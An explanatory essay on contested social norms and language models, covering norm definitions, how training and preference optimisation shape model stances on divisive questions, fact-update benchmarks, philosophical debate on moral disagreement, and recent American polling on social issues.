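# Contested social norms and language models: what a model can learn when a society has no single current answer

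## What is a contested norm, and how does a language model come to hold one?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Some of what it learns goes out of date, such as the name of a prime minister, and a developer can correct this because there is one right answer. Rules of behaviour are often harder to update. Within a single country, and sometimes a single family, many people live by a rule that many others reject, and there may be no single answer to which rule is current. Language models still answer questions about such rules every day, and they write letters, plans and advice that assume one rule or another. What it would mean to update a model on these rules is partly an engineering question, but it is also an old question in political philosophy about neutrality between ways of life.

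A domestic example shows most of the difficulties. A woman of twenty-six brings the boyfriend she lives with to her parents' house for the weekend, and her parents have to decide whether to make up one bedroom or two. In some families the couple would share a room and nobody would think about it, while in others everyone would expect two rooms and a request for one would cause an argument.

### What counts as a social norm

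Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, defines social norms by what people expect of one another. Her definition, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), starts from a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that the rule exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow it on condition that two beliefs hold:

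- an empirical expectation: enough people in P follow R in situations like S;
- a normative expectation: enough people in P expect me to follow R in those situations (and, for some followers, may reward or punish me).

In the bedroom case, R is "unmarried couples sleep apart under the parents' roof". The daughter is following a norm if she takes the spare room because she thinks that visiting couples in her family's circle generally sleep apart, and that her parents and their circle think she ought to. If she stopped believing either, she would no longer want to comply. Bicchieri does not put a number on "large enough", because people differ in how many others must conform before they do. On her account, a rule can be a norm even in a population that is not currently following it, as long as enough people would follow it given the right expectations.

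The conditional preference separates a social norm from a personal moral belief. A father who thinks sex before marriage is a sin will insist on two rooms whatever the neighbours do, while one who only dreads what the grandmother will say is following a norm. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, offers a rough test: whether other people's behaviour works as an excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "the other soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. The state enacts laws, names the people they bind and fixes the penalties, while a norm has no identifiable author and its sanctions run from gossip to ostracism. A convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, solves a coordination problem, so once people know what everyone else does, they have every reason to do the same. Norms, by contrast,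 tend to require something people would rather not do, such as sleeping in separate rooms when the couple would prefer to share.

People can badly misjudge what others believe. Bicchieri cites a study of Oregon landlords from the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. She suspects that norms about private behaviour, such as premarital sex, outlive their support because people don't see others breaking them and so assume that others comply. Language models risk a similar error because public endorsement of a norm shows up in writing more than private conduct does.

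Some philosophers define norms by personal attitudes rather than expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) compares Bicchieri's account with that of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members personally hold the matching attitude and a significant proportion know this. If the Oregon landlords answered honestly, they had no norm against unmarried tenants on this second account, though they may have had one on Bicchieri's. The choice of account affects measurement, since an ordinary opinion poll records respondents' attitudes but not what they think their neighbours expect. Bicchieri's account has an advantage for studying a divided society, because anyone using it must ask whose expectations count.

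### What makes a norm contested

The definition ties every norm to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one population and not in another. A norm is contested when both populations are sizeable and live in the same society at the same time. The woman's parents and her boyfriend's parents may live two streets apart, and each couple may be right about what its own friends and relatives expect.

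A contested norm is different from a changing one. Smoking in company without asking permission was once normal and is now rude, and a person who missed the shift is out of date. A norm may be contested for a time while it changes, but it can also stay contested without changing. Two religious communities, for example, can keep different rules about the spare room for generations.

A contested norm also differs from an unclear one. *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose, and Polarized Norms* (Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues, 2024) describes a community whose members give an average of two tokens out of four to a common pot. That average could mean that everyone gives two, that gifts are spread evenly from zero to four, or that half the members give four and the other half give nothing. Only the last pattern is a contested norm. In the experiment, different groups among 1,203 Americans saw distributions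 of these kinds and then played a two-person contribution game. Their choices roughly copied the distribution they had seen. Most people who saw a polarized community chose one extreme or the other, although a middling gift carried less risk, and their personal values influenced their choices more than when everyone in the community behaved alike. The game concerns money rather than morals, so it doesn't establish how people respond to contested moral norms. It does show that an average can hide the feature of a norm that people respond to most.

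Some apparent disagreements disappear once somebody describes the situation fully. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects 155,000 norms, each attached to a setting, a role and other details. For example, it is fine for a customer to drink coffee in a café, but not for a barista on shift. The answer to the bedroom question likewise changes if the couple are fifty or engaged, or if a small child is in the next room. The contested part is the disagreement that remains after such details are specified. Some remained in *NORMBANK* too. Outside evaluators marked only about half of the entries as fully correct, and the team attributes such disagreement to people's different pictures of the world, which probably reflect age, profession and outlook.

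Research on culture and language models often compares countries, but national borders are a poor guide to where norms are contested. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed comments from 2019 to 2023 in 13 Reddit communities and found that even closely related ones reward different behaviour. Readers of a forum for science questions, for instance, favour supportive replies much more than readers of its joke spin-off. These norms concern tone and are much milder than norms about sex or religion. Still, the same person can belong to both forums, and no single "American" or "British" norm would describe both. Survey evidence is needed to show how deep such divisions go on moral questions.

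### Where a model's norms come from

Saying that a language model holds a norm is shorthand for saying that, over many requests, its answers regularly endorse the rule or take it for granted. The model does not follow norms in Bicchieri's sense, because its compliance does not depend on expecting others to comply. The pattern in its answers has several sources.

The largest source of a model's norms is its training text, which includes little or nothing written after a date called the knowledge cutoff. The text mixes advice columns, novels, sermons and forum arguments from many decades, and people who write a lot are overrepresented in it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) name this text as one point where political slant enters a model, often unintentionally, and the human judges used in later training as another.

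That later training begins with example answers for the model to imitate. Preference training follows, in which the developer adjusts the model towards answers that human or AI judges prefer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested which of these steps sets a model's stances. They took four openly available models, saved copies at intervals during training, asked the copies 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, and used another model to sort the answers into support, neutral and oppose. The models' stances came mostly from the example answers, and formed quickly. One small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, with most of the shift in the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, it hardly moved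 towards neutrality and became 15 points more supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat probably made the model more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to give noncommittal replies. If so, a new model can learn to be noncommittal from an older one without any human having chosen that.

Preference training changed the model's stances less. In the usual datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values, so the model can learn little about values from comparing them. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose values differed, preference training shifted the stances by amounts that depended on the algorithm. Their conclusion that standard preference training rarely realigns a model may be a little strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points even with ordinary data. They left the question of how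 much of a stance was already present in the training text for later work.

Developers also write rules down. They may use these rules during training, to reward answers that follow them, or put instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Fisher and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, whose system prompts for its Claude models told them to avoid subjective political questions. Written rules are the easiest of these sources to inspect and revise.

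Finally, a model can learn a norm while it is being used. A user may state one ("my parents are strict about this"), or the model may retrieve a recent web page that describes one. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that models need to learn this way because norms vary too much between communities and change too fast for training text to track. They tested whether a model could learn a rule without being told it. A newcomer joined a group of models debating exam questions, and the others shared their reasoning only if its messages obeyed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". If it broke the rule, it received "No response." With only a record of recent debates to learn from, newcomers mostly failed, even when a frontier model supplied the reasoning. Adding components designed to infer norms helped unevenly, but the models then copied the group's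 irrelevant quirks along with the rule. Arbitrary wording rules are very different from family morality, and some of the models were small, but the result gives little reason to expect a model to notice a household's rule about bedrooms unless somebody mentions it.

### Description, verdict and default

A model can express a norm in three ways, and a developer can update one without changing the others. The description is what the model says people believe, such as how many parents today would object to the couple sharing a room. The verdict is what it says is right, such as whether these parents are being unreasonable. The default is what it does when nobody has asked about the norm. Suppose the mother asks for a cheerful message inviting the pair for the weekend. The model follows the norm against sharing if it writes that the spare room is ready for him, and the norm that allows sharing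 if it writes that the daughter's old room is ready for them both. It could avoid mentioning rooms, but not if the mother has asked for a plan of who sleeps where.

Language models can describe social norms very accurately. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios, and its predictions accounted for 89% of the variance in the average human ratings. This is strong evidence that the model can predict averages, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell a scenario that everybody finds middling from one that splits the raters into two camps, which is what matters for contested norms.

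A model connected to a search engine can find last month's poll when asked what parents think, so its description is current. When the same model is asked to write the invitation, nothing in the request prompts a search, because it doesn't look like a question about norms. The model falls back on patterns from its training, and the examples behind those may be ten years older than the poll. It can therefore report current opinion and still write the invitation according to a dated default. "Dated" here means that the default matches the habits of an earlier period, which plenty of families still have. Bhatia and colleagues measured answers to explicit questions, which bear mostly on verdicts, so whether defaults shift along with verdicts needs a separate test.

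### Three senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and their distinctions also apply to companies that build language models. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of aim fails when the state acts in order to make one way of life more or less successful. Neutrality of effect fails when a policy makes one way of life more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and nothing offsets this. Neutrality of treatment, which Patten defends, fails when policies accommodate some ways of life more than others. A government that establishes a church purely to strengthen its own authority does not aim to promote the religion, but it still treats one church better than others. A town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball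 and cricket alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. A company would violate neutrality of aim if it trained a model in order to make cohabitation respectable, neutrality of effect if the model left users more inclined to one view of cohabitation than they would otherwise have been, and neutrality of treatment if the model added a moral caveat to advice for strict parents but not for relaxed ones.

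Neutrality of effect is the most demanding of these, and few think it attainable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the liberal philosopher John Rawls thought it impossible. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of liberal neutrality, understood neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally, and objected that whether an act is neutral depends on a baseline that nobody has rational grounds to choose. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) repeats an example that Raz discussed, in which a father stays out of a quarrel between his two children, knowing that the stronger one will win. Fisher and colleagues draw on Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree to propose ways of approximating it in AI, but Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate it.

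This raises two questions about language models in a divided society. When a developer updates a model's verdicts and defaults on a contested norm, does the developer side with one group, and if so, in which of these senses? Researchers have also proposed several pluralist designs, including one in which the model reports how people's views divide. Is such a report a neutral alternative, or another way of taking part in the dispute?

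## Why does a fact have a current answer when a contested norm does not?

Whether a developer takes sides by updating a model depends partly on whether there is a correct answer to update it to. Nobody accuses a developer of partisanship for teaching a model that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo has changed clubs. Such updates are uncontroversial because three conditions hold:

- independent settlement: something other than the opinions of the people who disagree settles the answer (for Ronaldo, a contract);
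- an accepted source: people on all sides trust some source that reports the answer, such as the club or the league;
- replacement: the new answer takes the place of the old one, so anyone who still gives the old one is mistaken about the present.

### How researchers test for outdated facts

Tests of outdated knowledge depend on all three conditions. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, built a test called TempLAMA from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts started and stopped being true. It has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries covering 2010 to 2020. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid if the year is 2012 and with Juventus if it is 2019. Ordinary training ignores the date of each text, so a model trained on both statements may end up with little confidence in either club, which the researchers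 call averaging. Writing the year at the start of each training text raised one model's score only slightly, from 26.6 to 28.2 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer. The idea is still sound, because the conflicting statements about Ronaldo come from different years.

A year label would help much less with the question of whether an unmarried couple should share the spare room. Sermons and advice columns published in the same month disagree about this, so sorting them by date doesn't resolve the disagreement. A population label would help more, since each family may be right about the norm in its own circle, but it wouldn't settle what the parents ought to do.

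*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) tests whether a model's answers have been replaced by newer ones. Its test, DyKnow, covers 130 facts about political leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of organisations. It looks up each answer in Wikidata on the day of testing and counts the value with the latest start date as current. In December 2023, GPT-J, a model from 2021, gave outdated answers on 47% of the facts about political leaders, compared with 12% for GPT-4. GPT-J also placed Ronaldo at Real Madrid, which he had left three years before the model came out. The spare-room norm has no end date for Wikidata to record, and applying DyKnow's scoring rule to norms would treat whichever norm arose most recently as the current one, even if many families still kept the older one.

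A rule can have a current answer, just as a fact can. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that went out of date. Asked whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention, the model Llama 3.1 cited older, less protective American thresholds and missed that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. A lead limit is a rule about what people ought to do, but a developer can update it like any other fact because legislators set it, an official journal publishes it, and the new limit replaces the old one in the same jurisdiction. An employer may think the limit foolish and still agree about what it is. The rule for the spare room, by contrast, is contested, and no legislature sets it.

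Which of the three conditions a contested norm meets depends on what the user wants from the model. A description can meet all three. If someone asks what parents in a particular town expect of visiting couples, the parents' expectations settle the answer, whatever the researcher thinks of them. A good survey can report those expectations, and a later survey can replace it. A verdict on whether the couple should share a room has no accepted source, because the father's priest and the daughter's friends don't accept each other's authority. The newer view also hasn't replaced the older one, and people now hold both. Philosophers dispute whether anything apart from opinion settles the verdict. A default, such as the sleeping plan the mother asks for, has the same problems as a verdict, even though nobody has asked for a moral opinion.

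### Why fact tests contain so few disputes

The makers of fact tests work hard to find questions that meet these conditions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, accepting only questions with "a single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. One person wrote each question and supplied a source. A second person answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the answers matched. Writers also had to word their questions narrowly. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with a city or a law firm, so the question had to specify which.

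The resulting benchmark had 4,326 questions. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. For other questions, reputable sources disagreed about the answer, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later produced a 1,000-question version, *SimpleQA Verified*, with corrected labels and reconciled sources. Reconciling the sources makes sense for Nixon because he retired on a particular date, even if one of them has it wrong.

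*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,104 questions that Google uses to test what models remember. Annotators marked a proposed answer as inaccurate if they found online evidence both for and against it. They then corrected the item if a simple change would resolve the problem, and otherwise discarded it. For a separate set that tests the use of web search, three raters also had to agree that the answer was unique and unlikely to change within five years. Removing disputed answers is a reasonable way to measure factual recall, but it means that a high score is no evidence of how well a model handles disputes.

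Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, argue that the single-answer rule also favours knowledge that officials have written down. SimpleQA contains 117 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, all from one contributor. The founding date of Sonsón is easy to score, while the history of the people who lived there before the municipality existed is not. Some of the paper's statistics are weaker than its argument. Zahra and colleagues report that every SimpleQA question requires English-language archives, but every question's score on their own scale means that alternatives exist. They are right, though, that whether a question has one answer can depend on how somebody framed it as well as on its subject.

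### What training does with a 60/40 split

Ordinary users ask disputed questions too. Suppose 100 judges compare two answers to the question about the spare room. Sixty prefer the answer that the couple should share it (A), and 40 prefer the answer that they should sleep apart (B). What the model learns from these preferences depends on the training method.

The simplest method trains the model to make all 100 choices as probable as possible. If q is the model's probability for A, training maximises 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q). This expression peaks where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6, so the model learns the split exactly. But users won't see the split if the developer sets the model to output its most likely answer, because it will then output A every time. Scoring by accuracy also favours a model that always outputs A. It matches a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time, while a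 model that outputs A six times in ten matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Preference training can go further and remove most of the split from the model itself. In the usual procedure, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out, the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these scores to the judges' choices:

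P(a judge prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, and it gives 0.6 when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. A narrow majority therefore produces a small gap, so at this stage the reward model still reflects the division among the judges.

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). With two answers, this gives:

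odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(0.405/β) = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model is evenly divided, the starting odds are 1. With β = 0.1, the final odds are 1.5^10, or about 57.7 to 1, and the model gives A 98.3% of the time. Dividing by a small β turns a small gap into a large one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same two-answer rule and report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the optimum for three different majorities, again starting from even odds.

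| Judges who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without a penalty, a model would always give the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

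The 98% figure is the method's target under several assumptions, and an actual model may end up elsewhere. The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the judges' split exactly, that nothing tells the model which kind of judge it is serving, that training reaches the optimum, and that the starting model gives both answers equally often. If the starting model instead gave A only 1% of the time, the same training would raise A to just 37%, so the model would still usually give the answer that 60% of judges reject. Xiao and colleagues found that their starting models often strongly favored one of two sampled answers, possibly because the answers differed in length. They add that developers may stop training early, and that reward models often exaggerate the gaps in their data, which the choice of β may partly correct. Judges on both sides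 may also prefer a third answer, such as advice to ask the parents first.

A 60/40 split is realistic. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists four preference datasets. In the most divided one, an average of 63% of annotators supported the majority choice. But the researchers chose datasets in which annotators disagreed, and none is a collection of moral questions.

Evidence also suggests that finished models are much less divided than people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 everyday dilemmas, sampling each model 20 times per dilemma, and asked ten people to choose an action in each. Where people split about evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 83% of the time, so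 switching assistants would seldom give a user a different view. The dilemmas concerned traits such as empathy and assertiveness, and the researchers told the models to commit to one action, which rules out hedging. They did not compare the models before and after preference training, so the result is consistent with the derivation but does not show that preference training was the cause.

Slocum and colleagues propose a method that can preserve a split among judges in preference training by giving variety its own weight, separate from the penalty for leaving the starting model. They found that it performed best somewhere between ordinary preference training and full proportionality, possibly because much disagreement among judges is random error. If 60 judges say that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 40 say that it is Sydney, amplifying the majority makes the model more accurate.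 But if 60 would offer the couple one room and 40 would offer two, amplifying the majority removes a position that many people hold for reasons. The labels look identical in the two cases, so a developer who decides how much of the split to keep is also judging, perhaps without noticing, whether the question has a right answer that the minority has missed.

### Does moral disagreement show that there is no truth?

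J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) contains the best-known argument that moral disagreement shows, or is at least evidence, that there are no moral facts. Mackie observed that moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within one complex society. He granted that disagreement alone proves little, since biologists and historians disagree too and nobody infers that their subjects have no facts. His argument rested on what best explains the disagreement. Scientists usually disagree because they draw different inferences from incomplete evidence. People's moral views, he thought, mostly reflect the way of life they belong to. They approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If that is right, the daughter's parents and the boyfriend's parents disagree because they grew up among different people, not because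 one couple has detected a moral fact that the other has missed.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have several replies. David Brink argues in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that much moral disagreement depends on disagreement about other facts. If the father objects to the couple sharing because he thinks that living together before marriage leads to divorce, evidence about divorce could change his mind, and that part of the dispute would be open to ordinary updating. But this reply applies to only some moral disagreements. A mother who believes that God forbids sex outside marriage would not change her view after reading a divorce study, because no study will settle what God forbids.

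Another reply attributes the disagreement to human error. Moral questions often affect people's interests, and someone who profits from a practice has a motive to find it acceptable. David Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2009), separates several arguments that are usually treated as one. Some assume from the outset that realism is false, some present a fair challenge that realists may be able to meet, and some raise a serious problem, such as how people could know moral truths, that would remain even if everybody agreed. He concludes that disagreement itself carries almost no weight against realism. Russ Shafer-Landau notes in *Moral Realism* (2003) that philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about most of philosophy. If lasting disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, it would also count against Mackie's own thesis about morality, which philosophers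 still dispute.

The replies show that disagreement doesn't prove there is no moral truth. They are weaker against Mackie's explanation, which only has to be better than its rivals. Upbringing seems to explain much of what people think about rules for guests and bedrooms. But it also explains much of what people believe about medicine, and some of those beliefs are true. A developer therefore can't conclude from a 60/40 split in opinion that a question has no right answer.

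### A truth that nobody can look up

If the realists are correct and there is a truth about whether these parents should let the couple share the spare room, then the condition of independent settlement holds. The developer would still lack an accepted source, and so would have no agreed answer to train on. Sarah McGrath, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), points out that moral judgments lack an independent check. People who know no meteorology can find out which forecaster is reliable by seeing whether it rains. They have no comparable way to find out who is good at judging questions like the parents', because anyone who marks the answers must already have a view about which ones are right.

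A moral realist can fairly object that lacking an agreed test is different from lacking evidence. People give reasons for moral views, expose contradictions in them and sometimes change their minds, and a capable model might do all of this well. So it is too strong to say that morality has no answer to learn. Still, a developer can't take the answer from a source both sides accept, as it can for a question about Ronaldo's contract. It can rely on its own moral reasoning, or the model's, but people who reject the conclusion will also reject the claim that the reasoning was good.

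Moral relativists reach a similar practical result for a different reason. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that some moral judgements make sense only in relation to an agreement among a group of people. On a view like this, such a judgement needs a population label, just as a fact about football needs a year label. Each household may have a correct answer, and there is no further answer for the society that contains them both. Realists would reply that agreement is not enough to make a household's rule correct, since a group can agree on something cruel.

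Philosophers have also written a great deal about what people should believe when an equally well-informed and careful person disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have equally good records at mental arithmetic. He argues that both should become less confident, since neither has a special reason to think the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly had argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that the original evidence still counts, so someone who has reasoned correctly from it needn't give way merely because an equal has reasoned badly.

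Christensen's advice is hard to apply to moral disputes because the parties may not regard each other as equally reliable. Adam Elga, who defends giving equal weight to the views of one's peers, argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that opponents on abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too. Each therefore has reason, given her own views, to think the other less reliable on the whole subject. The same applies to the families arguing over the spare room if they also differ about marriage, religion and what children owe their parents. Even where equal weight does apply, it recommends being unsure which rule is right, not adopting a compromise in which the couple share on alternate visits.

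The size of a majority can be evidence that its answer is right. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is very likely to be right when there are many voters, each is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently. These conditions hold reasonably well for the judges trying to recall the capital of Australia. If Mackie's account of moral opinion is correct, they are doubtful in the spare room case, where thousands of people may share a view because they were all brought up in it. How to combine conflicting judgements when a model has to act is a separate problem.

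W. B. Gallie suggested another reason why some disputes last. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagined a sport in which the team that plays best is champion, but no official keeps score and each team's supporters value a different way of playing. Each group can argue sensibly for its team, but the others are never obliged to concede. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice were concepts like this. They are terms of praise, they have several parts that people can rank differently, and their rival users all claim loyalty to a shared original example.

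"Respect" in the family quarrel is a similar case, although it is less clear that the two sides share an original example. The parents think guests show respect by following the rules of the house, and the daughter thinks her parents would show it by treating her relationship as serious. Each side understands what the other means and can see some force in it. The model can't learn from a dictionary or a newer training set who is using the word correctly. Gallie's account leaves it unclear why people should keep arguing that their use of a word is the best one once they accept that no argument can establish this. But it does explain how both sides can argue rationally without moving towards agreement.

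### Norms that used to be contested

Some moral disputes seem to end. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, which respectable people once defended in print. These cases are a problem for the view that contested norms can never have an answer. If the question of slavery has an answer now, it is natural to say that it also had one in 1780, and that the abolitionists were right while they were still a minority.

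Mackie could reply that ways of life changed and opinions followed. Elizabeth Anderson's *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) is more favourable to moral learning. She treats the abolition of slavery in Britain's colonies partly as an experiment that let people compare what defenders of slavery had predicted about free labour with what freed people did. On her account, political struggle also forced slaveholding societies to listen to people whose claims they had been able to ignore. A society can therefore have reasons for changing its norms, and its later view can be better informed.

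When nearly everyone agrees on a norm, a developer can again treat the new answer as replacing the old one, and has little need for a source that satisfies two sides. A model can learn that slavery is wrong without the developer having to settle whether objective moral facts exist, as realists hold and Mackie denied. But agreement is not a reliable test of truth. In the early twentieth century, much educated opinion in several countries favoured eugenics, and in 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one. A model trained on the respectable opinion of that year could have learned to recommend compulsory sterilisation, which most people now find appalling.

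The history of settled norms also shows only that some disputes end, not which of today's disputes will end or which side will prevail. A developer who updates a model towards the side that is gaining support is predicting that more people will hold that view in the future, which is not in itself a reason to think the view is true. Under the conditions of the 60/40 calculation, preference training on the judgements of 1780 would have amplified the majority view on slavery and nearly eliminated the abolitionist view, which turned out to be right.

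### Facts that people dispute

The contrast between facts and contested norms is also open to challenge because many facts are in dispute. Some of these disputes are about definitions. For years China gave the height of Mount Everest as 8,844 metres and Nepal gave it as 8,848, largely because China measured to the rock and Nepal to the snow on top. In 2020 the two governments announced a joint figure of 8,848.86 metres. They could do so because they already agreed that the mountain existed and broadly agreed on how to measure it.

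Other factual disputes look much more like moral ones. In 2024, 37% of Americans told Gallup that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. That share is close to the minority in the 60/40 example, and many of these people do not accept geologists or biologists as authorities on the matter. Independent settlement still holds, because the age of humanity does not depend on what people believe. If a question had a current answer only when everyone accepted it, a model could not be out of date about human origins either.

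The developer has an independent check here that it lacks for the spare room, of the kind McGrath found missing in ethics. Methods of dating rocks and bones can be checked against one another and against objects of known age, and they make predictions that could fail. The difference isn't absolute, because deciding that such evidence should outweigh scripture relies on a norm about what people ought to believe, and some people reject that norm. Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that moral facts and facts about what it is reasonable to believe either both exist or neither does. But most people who reject the dating of fossils rely on the same habits of testing and prediction when they choose a mechanic or a surgeon, so a developer can appeal to a standard they use themselves. A shared standard of that sort is much harder to find for the spare room.

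Many disputes fall between these cases. The European Union's usual measure counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median, while the official American measure uses a threshold based on the cost of food in the 1960s and adjusted for prices. The two measures can classify the same household differently. People argue over which reflects the better idea of poverty, much as Gallie would expect, but once somebody chooses a measure, there is a current figure for it. The spare-room question also has a current answer once somebody specifies whose expectations they mean, but a mother who asks only for a plan of who sleeps where hasn't specified this.

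## What would the current norm be in a divided society?

No long-running survey of Americans covers whether an unmarried couple can share a spare room. The closest question is from the polling company Gallup (2026), which asked in May 2026 whether sex between an unmarried man and woman is morally acceptable. 65% said it was and 31% said it was wrong. A developer who wanted to teach a model the current American norm might start there and conclude that the couple can share. But "current norm" could also mean the view of the young, the view that is gaining ground, the law, professional usage, or the rule in the family's own community. These can all differ from the majority view and from one another.

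### How Americans divide on four questions

The table covers four questions that pollsters repeat. In the first three rows, the national, party and age figures come from the same May poll, for which Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone. In the last row, they come from two reports by PRRI, an institute that studies religion and public life. *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) has the newest national and party figures, and *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) has the age figures, drawn from more than 22,000 interviews in 2025. The second report also supplies the religious figures in the first and last rows. The other religious figures come from a 2023–24 Pew Research Center survey, which Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Religion and views on LGBTQ issues and abortion*.

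| Position | All adults | Democrats / Republicans | Youngest / oldest adults | Religious groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law should recognise same-sex marriages | 65% | 87% / 37% | 78% / 52% | 82% of people with no religion and 37% of white evangelical Protestants agree |
| Abortion is morally acceptable | 49% | 73% / 18% | 68% / 37% | 65% of evangelical Protestants and 47% of all Christians want it illegal in most or all cases |
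| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 38% | 60% / 5% | 57% / 24% | 58% of people with no religion and 32% of those with one call wider acceptance of transgender people a change for the better |
| Laws should protect gay and transgender people from discrimination | 68% | 88% / 52% | 70% / 74% | 82% of people with no religion and 54% of white evangelical Protestants agree |

Gallup compares adults under 35 with those 55 and over, and PRRI compares those under 30 with those 65 and over. Gallup asked only about 750 people each moral question, so its figures for any one group are rough.

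National support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, and has since fallen to 65%. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) attributes most of the recent change to Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%. Democrats' support is the same as in 2022. Smith and colleagues found that between 2014 and 2023–24, support rose from 57% to 70% among Catholics and from 40% to 56% in historically Black Protestant churches, and fell in no religious group. They advise some caution because Pew switched from telephone interviews to a mainly online survey between those dates.

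National opinion on abortion barely changed between 1975 and May 2009. The share of Americans who wanted it legal under any circumstances went from 21% to 22%, and the share who wanted it illegal in all circumstances went from 22% to 23%. According to Gallup's *Republicans', Dems' Abortion Views Grow More Polarized*, Democrats' and Republicans' views diverged over the same period. By 2026, 55% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans wanted abortion legal under any circumstances.

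Support for anti-discrimination laws has also changed little overall, from 71% in 2015 to 68% in 2026, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans has grown from 17 points to 36. Between 2015 and 2025, support fell from 80% to 70% among adults under 30 and rose from 61% to 74% among those 65 and over, making the older group the more supportive of the two.

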